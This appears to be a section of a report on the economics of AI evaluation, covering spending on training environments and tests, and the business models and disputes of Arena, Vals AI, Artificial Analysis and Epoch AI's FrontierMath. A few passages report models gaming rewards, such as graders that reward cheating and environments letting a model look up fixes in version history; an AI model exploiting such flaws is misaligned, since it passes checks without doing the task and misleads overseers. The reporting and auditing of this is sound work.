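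Later figures cover broader categories. *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, September 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on training data made by people. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* puts the six largest Chinese developers' combined spending with American data companies at about $500 million a year, but found no separate estimate for training environments.

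Sellers are growing quickly. 張 reports that Snorkel AI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it (about $559 million) came from a small group of companies that build general-purpose AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

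Only a small part of this money goes to tests. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. If both kinds of request were worth the same on average, tests would account for 5% to 9% of spending. Each leading developer, spending $1 billion a year, would then spend $48 million to $91 million on tests, enough for roughly 100 to 180 tests at APEX's cost. This is a very rough illustration, since the ratio comes from one person and the $1 billion covers much more than environments. Still, it suggests that developers could pay for many expensive tests without changing their budgets much.

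### Mechanize on cheap training tasks

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), Mechanize's founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, argue that developers should pay more for each training task. Their argument starts from the cost of the computing that a task uses.

They took the price of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which charged customers $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. A developer that uses its computers for training gives up the chance to sell that output, so they treated the price as the true cost. In their experience, an attempt at an advanced training task already ran to about 100,000 tokens. Attempts were getting five times longer each year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. One attempt would then cost

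500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $7.50

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its R1 model with groups of 64 attempts per task, which would bring the cost of one training run to

64 × $7.50 = $480

Developers use a task in several runs. With five runs, the total is

5 × $480 = $2,400

At the 2025 length of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480, which fits their advice that paying much less than $500 per task was already inefficient.

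Mechanize argues in an article that tasks and computing are complements, so each is worth more when the other is good. A developer that spends $2,400 running a $100 task saves a little on the task but risks wasting the computing. Mechanize predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models, and would rely less on automatically generated tasks and more on full-time specialists. The company sells carefully made tasks of this kind, and its article ends with a job advertisement.

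The arithmetic is correct, but the price of a task depends on how much a better task improves the training. Suppose training on a $100 task uses $2,400 of computing and produces $2,400 worth of improvement. Paying $900 more for a better task makes sense only if it raises the value of that improvement by at least 37.5%. Some changes, such as repairing a grader that rewards cheating, easily do this, but others, such as making documents more realistic, may not.

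The forecast may also have been too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more for the average task. Many training tasks are much shorter than 500,000 tokens. Prices to customers include a profit margin, so the computing might cost the developer only a third of that price. With 100,000 tokens per attempt and a cost of $5 per million, the total falls from $2,400 to $160. Developers may also struggle to increase their spending on tasks as fast as their spending on computing, because managing thousands of experts is less routine than buying more computing.

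The available prices mostly support this objection. Five months after the forecast, most tasks in Barber and Denain's interviews cost $200 to $2,000. In November 2026, Huxiu reported Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for records of real users' behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for complex work involving several tools. A few thousand dollars does not appear to be the normal price, although American prices may have risen more and the hardest tasks already cost more than Mechanize predicted.

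Developers still use automatically produced tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from public software, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $2,400 each, they would have cost $59 million. The SWE-rebench project shows how such extraction works. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes, discards those with poor descriptions or no tests, and has an AI model write instructions for installing each program. It then runs the tests to confirm that they fail before the change and pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

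If buyers fully accepted Mechanize's argument, they would check tasks carefully before training on them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed did rank resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a task. That priority also helps test builders, because a task that rewards cheating is as bad for testing as it is for training. But in practice, the checking falls short. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 model let a model look up the fix in the software's version history. Employees told them that Chinese developers put too few people on the problem because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking support for a project to audit such environments, so they have an interest in describing the problem as serious.

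### Why a test case may be worth more than a training task

Mechanize also argues that developers will pay more per case for tests than for training. Reinforcement learning gets little from each task and needs great variety, so developers buy tasks in bulk and accept some bad ones. With tests, researchers can learn a lot from a few hundred good cases. Their time is also scarce, and a noisy or faulty case can waste it on a problem that doesn't exist, so it is worth paying extra to make each case reliable.

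Developers also use more computing on each test case than on each training task. They repeat a trusted test dozens of times on each new checkpoint, but use a training task in only a few runs. If a developer runs a case 24 times on each of 200 checkpoints, it makes 4,800 attempts, 15 times the 320 in the training calculation above. At $7.50 each, those attempts would cost $36,000, so even a $2,500 case would add only 7% to the cost. Training still uses more computing overall because it involves far more tasks.

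The argument is plausible, but there are no published prices to test it. Mercor spent about $2,500 per task on APEX, slightly above the usual price of a training task, as Mechanize would predict. But APEX is a published benchmark, and nobody bought its tasks at that price. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in both of its arguments, since both support paying more for the kind of work it sells.

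The market for test cases can be small even if each one sells for a high price, because a developer may need few of them. For example, a developer that needs 200 excellent test cases at $5,000 each and 20,000 ordinary training tasks at $500 each would spend $1 million on testing and $10 million on training.

The same reasoning explains why other companies buy so little. Mechanize's employees estimate that a customer chooses between at most six to ten models, and does so rarely, whereas a developer compares hundreds of checkpoints. Most customers read the scores that developers and other organisations publish.

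### Building in-house or buying outside

Developers can also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been doing substantially more of this. Building in-house avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps training priorities secret. For some subjects, especially AI research, the developer's own staff are also the best experts available.

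Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, leaving a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. A developer that hired the same people directly could therefore save at most a third of the price, and would have to recruit, manage and check them itself. The saving could be as much as $33 million on $100 million of purchases, enough to pay for a large internal team, but at most $165,000 on a single $500,000 test. Developers therefore have more reason to build in-house if their needs are large and steady, and to buy if they need tests only occasionally.

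Secrecy is harder to price. An outside supplier learns what a developer is trying to improve, and may also work for its rivals. After Meta bought a large stake in the data company Scale AI, several other developers mostly stopped using it so that Meta would not see what data they wanted, according to Kourabi and Patel. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business after a security breach. In late 2026 the founders of Scale AI and micro1, both rivals of Mercor, criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that Mercor's chief executive denied helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Such disputes give developers another reason to insist on exclusive contracts or do the work themselves.

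The main advantage of an outside supplier is speed. Data companies have already recruited thousands of experts and can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. They also have systems for catching poor work, and several people told Barber and Denain that quality control is the hardest part of expanding production.

The leading developers buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. To manage them, it has built a shared platform and requires most suppliers to use standard software. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more overall, and is building its own team to produce data. Individual research teams make many of Google DeepMind's purchases. Google owns products such as Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't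 need to pay anyone to imitate them.

Automation could lead developers to build more in-house. Wing VC's *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market* argues that the market exists only because much of the work is still manual, and that developers would do it themselves if they could automate it from start to finish. Wing VC has a stake in the market's survival because it has invested in Bespoke Labs, but it describes the main threat to sellers. AI systems can already produce some kinds of test item very cheaply, and the developers have the best models for this.

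Mercor is looking for other customers. It expects the makers of general-purpose models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, 茄子 reports, as smaller AI companies and large companies outside the AI industry buy more testing and training. It also plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In early 2026, however, its income still came almost entirely from a few developers.

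### When the best tests stay private

Private testing benefits the public somewhat, because a developer that knows where its model fails can make a better product. But a developer with hundreds of private scores can publish only the few that make its model look good, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests or use them to compare rival models.

Developers have little reason to share a test that helps them compete. Wang's opinion article *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (2026) calls in-house evaluation "the new competitive differentiator". If that view spreads, developers will understand their models better while customers, investors and regulators keep relying on older or weaker public tests.

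Public tests leave large gaps. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 public benchmarks of AI agents that the best models had not saturated. Only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task represented by at least five test questions. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and much worse among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor sells tests, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, and other benchmarks may cover some of them. The pattern nevertheless fits the demand for training tasks, which has been strongest in coding. Some private tests probably cover the missing occupations, but a hospital choosing an AI system cannot consult them.

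Exclusivity also raises the price of making a test public. Suppose a foundation wants to buy and publish 200 tasks that would each sell for $1,000 without exclusive rights. The seller can't expect to sell the tasks to anyone else once they are public, so the foundation would have to match what a developer would pay for exclusive rights. At four to five times the ordinary price, the set would cost $800,000 to $1 million instead of $200,000.

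## How independent testing companies earn money

Because developers keep their tests private, everyone else depends on outside evaluators. Most of these evaluators publish their main results for free and earn money by selling other things, such as private results, market data, advice or access to the programs that check answers. Companies in other businesses also publish tests, mainly to attract customers for their own products.

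### Arena's private evaluations

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later went by LMArena. Visitors to its website type a request, receive answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one before seeing the models' names. Arena uses the votes to produce public rankings for text, coding, images and other uses. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite these rankings when they release a model.

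LMArena earned nothing for its first two and a half years. In September 2025 it introduced a paid service called AI Evaluations for AI developers and other companies. It promised customers a detailed analysis of how a model performs with real users, samples of the votes and comments behind the analysis, and fixed delivery dates. Voting, using the models and viewing the public leaderboard remain free. The company also promises to test every publicly released model by the same method, whether or not its developer is a customer.

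Developers get the most from private testing before a release. Under Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. An unreleased model appears on the site under a code name. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, gives the developer the results privately and removes the model. The developer can withdraw the model early and can test several versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises this practice for biasing the public rankings. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

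Arena also gives developers the conversations that users had with their unreleased models, to help improve them. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which mostly sell human work for training models. Because customers are buying these conversations as well as a score, Arena's income probably overstates what developers would pay for test results alone.

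### Income that depends on use

In June 2026, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that Arena's annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in December 2025. Annualised revenue is recent income scaled up to a full year, so the June figure means Arena was earning about $8.3 million a month.

Arena's customers pay for the testing they use. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, says the bill depends on the number of comparisons, votes and requests. A customer with no model to test next month can pay nothing, whereas a subscriber normally pays until the contract ends.

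Annualised revenue based on a single month can be misleading. Suppose five developers each release two models a year and buy their testing from the same evaluator. Each spends $1.5 million a month in the two months before a release and $250,000 in every other month, or $8 million a year, so the evaluator earns $40 million a year. If all five are preparing releases in the same month, the evaluator earns $7.5 million that month and can report annualised revenue of $90 million. In a month when none of them is, it earns $1.25 million, or $15 million annualised. If each developer bought a yearly subscription for $8 million instead, annualised revenue would be $40 million in every month.

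Releases are spread out, and developers that test new versions all year round provide steadier income. When customers pay by use, an evaluator's income can also grow quickly as they test more, without new contracts. But Arena has sold evaluations for little more than a year, so it is too early to know how much its customers will spend when they are releasing fewer models.

Investors appear confident in Arena. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that they valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January. The October valuation was about 31 times annualised revenue, down from 57 times in January. Arena again reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million, a mark it had already passed in June, so the announcement doesn't show whether sales kept growing.

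### Why Arena says little about expert tests

Arena gives its voters free access to AI models instead of paying them. By June 2026 they had cast more than 82 million votes. Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares them with the doctors, lawyers and other experts whose time Mercor sells to developers for $60 to $200 an hour. If a vote takes three minutes, 82 million votes represent 4.1 million hours of work, which would have cost $246 million at Mercor's lowest price.

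Users also keep supplying new requests, so Arena doesn't have to pay anyone to write test items or replace old ones, the two costs that make expert tests so hard to finance. It still has other large expenses, including computing for millions of free conversations and fees for using other companies' models.

The votes measure which answer people prefer. This is useful to a developer that wants people to enjoy using its chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct. Few voters could tell whether a legal memo like the one in APEX was right about who owned a musician's albums, and many might prefer a confident, well-written one that was wrong.

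Developers have spent a lot of money with Arena, an outside evaluator, but this doesn't show that they would pay enough for professional-level tasks with expert marking criteria to cover the cost of writing them.

### Yupp and Design Arena

Yupp, Arena's closest imitator, failed within a year. It opened in June 2025 with more than 500 models and $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Like Arena, Yupp had users compare answers from different models, but it offered them rewards in cryptocurrency and hoped to sell the resulting data to AI developers.

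Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, after attracting 1.3 million users and several AI developers as paying customers. AI Directory reports that its founder, Pankaj Gupta, told users the main reason was a lack of "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted its product. Infinity Compliance adds that Gupta blamed the rise of agents. Choosing between two written answers reveals little about whether an agent can complete a long task. The newsletter Failory also attributes the closure to developers moving their spending from ordinary users' preferences to data labelled by experts.

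These changes in demand cannot be the whole explanation, because Arena's annualised revenue more than tripled between December and June. Arena was much better known and had about 5 million monthly visitors in January, nearly four times the number of users Yupp signed up in its lifetime. It also did not pay its voters. Arena later added a way to test agents that uses votes and signs such as user corrections and confirmed success.

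Design Arena sells a service very similar to Arena's, although The Next Web described Arena as having no direct competitor left after Yupp closed. Design Arena's users ask for a website, logo, video or other design and rank the work of four unnamed models. Sacra estimates that the company, with about 10 employees, reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from private evaluations and preference data for a few leading AI developers. That would be about $6 million per employee, which would be hard to match for a company that had to pay experts to write and check every test item.

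### Artificial Analysis and subscriptions

Artificial Analysis publishes comparisons of AI models' ability, price and speed. Its founders started it as a side project in 2023, while one of them was building a legal AI assistant and needed to choose a model. They run the tests themselves because developers ask the questions in different ways and sometimes choose the way that makes their own model look better. They also open accounts under other names, so that a company can't give them a better version of its model than ordinary customers get.

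Artificial Analysis publishes its main comparisons for free and sells subscriptions. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a Pro subscription at $417 a month per user, or about $5,000 a year. Subscribers can download the data, build their own charts and read industry reports. Larger organisations can negotiate a price for an Enterprise subscription, which adds workshops, advice on AI strategy and forecasts of the computing market.

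The founders told the podcast Latent Space that the company earns money from these business subscriptions and private tests for AI companies. Nobody pays to appear on the public leaderboard. According to AI Engineer's *Artificial Analysis*, a newer product, Optima, lets customers build tests from their own data or records of their agents' work, then compare models by quality, cost and time per task.

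Subscriptions suit this kind of information because each new model or price cut gives customers a reason to look again, even if the test items are the same. Subscription income is also easier to predict than Arena's, and a thousand small subscribers have much less bargaining power than five large developers.

One hundred Pro subscriptions to Artificial Analysis would bring in $500,000 a year, roughly the cost of APEX. But subscribers are also paying for price data, reports and software, and the company has to run every new model. If subscribers mainly want to know which model is cheapest for a given level of quality, a second expert review of each answer key may bring in few extra subscriptions. The company doesn't publish its revenue, so it is unclear how much is left for building new tests.

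### Vals AI and private expert tests

Vals AI comes closest to selling expensive expert tests. It works with specialists to write tasks in law, finance, medicine, coding and other fields, and it keeps its own test sets private but publishes the scores. Its chief executive writes in *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) that the largest American developers have cited these scores when releasing models, and that companies use Vals AI to choose models and to compare their own products with the best available.

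A customer can also test its own AI product privately. The customer assembles realistic inputs, such as a tax question or a picture of a mortgage document, and specifies what a correct answer must contain. Vals AI marks the answers automatically and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Sacra's *Vals AI* describes negotiated contracts that combine a subscription with charges based on the amount of testing, and there is no public price list. By this account, the public benchmarks earn little directly but persuade customers that the private service is worth buying.

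Subscriptions give Vals AI more secure income than usage charges alone would. A company that checks its product after every software change needs tests continually, unlike one that chooses a new model once a year. But Sacra warns that much of Vals AI's income could keep coming from custom projects. Each project needs new expert work, so costs would rise with sales.

Vals AI is also trying to make custom tests cheaper. Its Vals Smith product builds test tasks with hidden checks from changes that programmers have already accepted into a customer's code, so the test fits the customer's software and nobody has to write the items from scratch. However, as with SWE-bench Verified, checks taken from past changes can be too narrow and reject correct solutions.

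In August 2026 Vals AI raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Krishnan reported that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that the number of customers had doubled, but gave no amounts. If revenue in 2025 was $500,000, it would now be $4 million, enough for a handful of tests on the scale of APEX. If it was $3 million, it would now be $24 million. Demand is rising, but revenue may not cover the cost of the tests, and for now investors can pay for any shortfall.

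The tests also need regular replacement. In May, Vals AI replaced CorpFin, a finance test that no longer distinguished between the best models, with a test of building financial models in Excel. Partners at a16z, the venture capital firm that led the August investment, describe this change in *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). They add that Vals AI limits how often it runs its private tests, to reduce leaks and gaming. This makes the test items last longer but also limits how many runs the company can sell.

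One recent project could spread the cost of a test among the companies it compares. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* announces a comparison of web search tools in partnership with the search companies Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily. Each tool works with the same AI model on private legal and financial tasks, so differences in the scores should come from the search tool. If all the competitors in a small market contributed to such a test, none could leave the others to pay for it, but they would all be paying the organisation that ranks them.

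### Epoch AI's price for using up a test

Epoch AI, a non-profit organisation, charges for a test that customers can use up by solving its problems. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Each comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem, for example, asks for a polynomial whose solutions have a particular, very complicated pattern of symmetry. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have not found one, although a computer can quickly check any candidate.

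The problems are public, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers, the programs that check solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the proceeds help pay for the benchmark, whose main cost is paying mathematicians. Epoch AI will try to promptly check solutions sent by email, but a developer making thousands of attempts needs the program. OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026.

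Epoch AI removes a problem from the benchmark once someone publishes a solution, because later models can look it up. It gives this loss of problems as a reason for the fee. It offers everyone access on the same terms and gives no buyer exclusive rights. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the problem's author when a verifier accepts a solution.

The price needed to replace the problems depends on how many people and AI systems solve. Let s be the number solved in a year, c the cost of writing one problem and its verifier, and b the number of buyers. Some problems have no solution, and their share is u. If the mathematicians can't tell in advance which these are, they must write 1/(1 − u) new problems for every solvable one they want to add. The yearly fee per buyer is then

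s × c / [(1 − u) × b]

Suppose each problem costs $10,000 and six are solved in a year. Both figures are invented, since Epoch AI quotes its price on request. If a quarter of problems have no solution, mathematicians must write eight new ones to replace the six. A single buyer would have to pay $80,000 a year, while five buyers would pay $16,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the real problems have no solution. The single buyer would pay about $67,000 a year at 10% and $100,000 at 40%.

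The fee must rise as models improve, because solved problems must be replaced faster. If the next generation of models solves 12 problems a year, the single buyer's share doubles to $160,000, even if new problems cost no more to write. A quarter of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's other set of open problems, were solved within about two months.

If Epoch AI charges a flat yearly fee, a buyer pays nothing extra for solving another problem, although replacing that problem costs about $13,300 in the example and the other buyers lose the use of it. A charge for each solution would cover that loss, but it would bring in nothing in a year when no model solved a problem, and Epoch AI would still have to maintain the verifiers. A modest access fee plus a charge for each solution would cover both the solved problems and the maintenance.

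This pricing is easy to apply to open problems because everyone can see when a problem is used up, so Epoch AI can charge for it. With an ordinary secret test, each run may expose items to a developer, and nobody knows how much secrecy has been lost. Vals AI deals with this by limiting the number of runs.

### Epoch AI's clients and donors

Epoch AI is unusually open about who pays it. Its disclosure, *Funders*, names 13 organisations as clients or partners, six of them for work on tests. It does not give amounts and may omit projects worth less than $30,000.

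| Organisation | Testing work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Development of FrontierMath (2024–25), an audit of its data and a verifier for Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations (2025), a test of its AI mathematics assistant on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
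| METR | Building a software engineering benchmark (2025) |

Five of the six are AI companies, and the sixth, METR, is an evaluator. The other seven organisations include two investment firms, the European Union's AI Office and a British government department. They mostly obtained advice or research from Epoch AI on subjects such as trends in AI training and its demand for electricity. The investors and government bodies on this list did not buy tests, although they have good reasons to want better ones.

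Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants and uses any profit to support its public research, but most of its money comes from donors. The largest, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A grant from Schmidt Sciences paid for the Open Problems pilot, so Epoch AI did not have to recover the whole cost of starting the benchmark from verifier fees. A commercial builder without such a grant would have to charge more. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and owns most of its problems. Epoch AI alone owns Open Problems, so it can sell access to several buyers.

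### Tests that advertise something else

A company with another profitable product doesn't need to charge for its tests. Mercor publishes APEX and other benchmarks, but earns its money by supplying experts and training data. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows the scores beside an offer of more than 50,000 tasks that developers can immediately license for training.

Mercor spent a little over $500,000 on its APEX benchmark, less than 0.1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. It keeps about a third of its revenue after paying its contractors, so it would recover that cost if the benchmark led to about $1.5 million in extra sales. One more contract for training data may be enough, whereas an independent company would need to find customers for the test itself.

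Some of the benchmarks directly advertise Mercor's products. Mercor has added new tasks to well-known public tests, and most models do worse on the extended versions. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.4% on the original and 67.7% on Mercor's version. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the old ones in training. Either way, a developer has a reason to buy new tasks from Mercor.

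Mercor also builds tests with companies that sell AI products, including Harvey in law, Ramp in accounting and Sierra in customer service. These companies can supply realistic tasks from their fields. The tests can help them choose models for their products and show potential customers that they understand the work.

Cognition has similar reasons for publishing FrontierCode. A respected coding benchmark helps establish its expertise with buyers of coding agents like its own. Cognition could recover the cost through sales of its agent or by choosing better models for it, without charging for scores. Because the tasks are private, the company also keeps an advantage in understanding where each model fails.

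Scale AI has copied Arena's method. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a public ranking based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, who are unpaid but get free access to expensive models.

A company that uses a benchmark to advertise its expert work has a reason to make the test realistic, and an embarrassing error could drive customers away. It also has a reason to replace a saturated test, since a leaderboard on which every model scores 98% attracts little attention. But it gains most from improvements that potential customers notice, and they are more likely to notice difficult tasks and famous partners than careful checks of the answer key. The company may also choose subjects where it has something to sell and drop a test that no longer brings in business.

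These free tests make it harder for companies to sell evaluations. A customer who can read the APEX and FrontierCode results for free will pay an independent evaluator only for what those tests leave out, such as a test of the customer's own software. The public benefits from the free scores, but their supply depends on how well other businesses do.

### Few customers and unknown spending on validity

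The testing companies with the largest known incomes appear to depend on very few customers. Sacra infers from Arena's rapid growth that its early revenue came mainly from a few AI developers and large companies, and describes Design Arena's revenue similarly. If Design Arena's estimated $60 million a year came equally from four developers, losing one would cut its revenue by $15 million. Its computing costs would barely fall, because they depend on how many people use its free website. Sacra also warns that developers could replace Arena with their own data and AI judges.

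Artificial Analysis and Vals AI seem to have a wider range of customers. Artificial Analysis sells to small organisations as well as large ones, and Sacra lists banks and hospitals among Vals AI's customers. This should make them less vulnerable to one developer's decision, but neither has published its revenue or the share that comes from its largest customers.

Even less is known about how much of this income is spent on making tests more valid. None of these companies publishes a budget that separates expert review and error correction from computing, sales and software. Sacra lists expert-written tests and human quality checks among Vals AI's main costs but doesn't estimate either. Of the donations to Epoch AI with published amounts, only two are specifically for benchmarks: $70,000 to improve FrontierMath and $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. Epoch AI may spend much more on benchmarks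 from its general funds.

OpenAI's 2026 project with Epoch AI to audit FrontierMath's data is the clearest example of a customer trying to make sure a test is valid. OpenAI had access to most of the answers and had its own mathematicians to examine them. Few other buyers of a secret test would have both.

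## Trust in secret tests and tests paid for by the company tested

Secrecy keeps a test useful and saleable, but it also means that outsiders, such as a bank reading a score, have to take the evaluator's word that the items are sound and the marking is fair.

Payment creates a similar difficulty, because the companies most willing to pay for a test are usually the ones whose models are being tested. An evaluator with four customers that pay equal amounts risks a quarter of its income whenever it reports something that one of them dislikes. It can avoid this without falsifying a result, by dropping an awkward task, giving the model an extra attempt or leaving a finding out of the summary.

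Secret tests are harder to trust when the company being tested pays for them. The payment gives readers a reason to doubt the test's builder, and the secrecy prevents them from inspecting the test for signs that the builder favoured the client.

### The FrontierMath agreement

FrontierMath raised concerns about both secrecy and funding by a company being tested. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for the work. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

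Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model and claimed a FrontierMath score of 25%. Epoch AI then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

In January 2025 meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, complained that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided email and shared online editors to stop the problems from leaking, while Epoch AI was giving the problems to OpenAI. meemi argued that they should have been told their work might help make AI more capable before they decided whether to take part.

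Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. It had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. He wrote that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing its funder and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later stated that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are compatible if the contract only prohibited naming OpenAI, but outsiders can't check because the contract is not public.

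Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Several people asked for it in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written agreement would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had complied, and developers often train on test data without noticing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could keep the agreement and still use the problems to compare hundreds of checkpoints and choose the best training methods. Its rivals could see only the scores that Epoch AI published.

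The held-out set was meant to show whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said during the dispute that the set was still in development. He believed the 25% score was genuine but could not yet confirm it. Even a finished set of 50 problems can detect only large effects. If a model can really solve 25% of such problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 250 exposed problems and the 50 others is

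√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)] ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The gap would have to reach about 13 points to be clear evidence of a leak. Withholding the solutions to half of the 300 problems would have lowered that only to about 10 points, and OpenAI would have received much less of what it was paying for.

OpenAI also received the questions in the held-out set, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI later protected Tier 4 better by keeping 20 problems entirely to itself.

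After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce sponsorship publicly. It now says it looks for projects that give it full editorial independence over anything published. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which would give it a financial stake in the industry even if it had no clients there.

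### Private testing at Arena

A dispute over Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two AI answers, was about unpublished scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the best results. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

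Choosing the best of many scores can inflate a ranking even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 6 points, because users' votes vary. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 12 points too high. On Arena's scale, a 12-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, a small advantage but enough to reorder closely matched models.

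Arena replied with a similar estimate, an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It said this advantage disappears as users vote on the released model. It also said that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation, and argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

Arena is probably right that the statistical error fades if the company releases the version it tested and users keep voting on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers. A company that privately tests 27 versions also learns a lot about what Arena's voters like and can tune its model to please them, an advantage that new votes don't remove.

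The two sides also disagreed about access and data. In the table, "open-weight" models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, and ArenaHard is a separate test made from the kinds of requests Arena's users send.

| Subject | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests | An unstated policy favoured a few companies | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could use it if Arena had capacity |
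| Share of comparisons | 61.4% for closed models, 29.7% for open-weight and 8.9% for fully open-source | 40.9% for open models of all kinds |
| How often models appear | Up to 34% a day for OpenAI or Google, ten times the maximum for developers such as Allen AI | Users see the best models more often because this improves the service |
| Training on Arena's data | Raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed items and an AI judge, so the result says nothing about Arena's own scores |

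The figures for open models nearly agree, since 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6% and Arena's figure is 40.9%. Closed models received most of the training data, and the doubled win rate on similar requests in ArenaHard suggests that this data is valuable, though human votes would be stronger evidence.

Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. Because Arena calculates scores from head-to-head results, a retired model keeps a score based on old opponents and old requests, and that score may no longer be comparable with those of other models.

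Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on Arena, and they disclosed this interest. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared less often than closed models. Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

The study recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. It also recommended that Arena choose models for comparison more fairly, retire closed and open models at equal rates, and list every model it removed. Arena planned to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the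 released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

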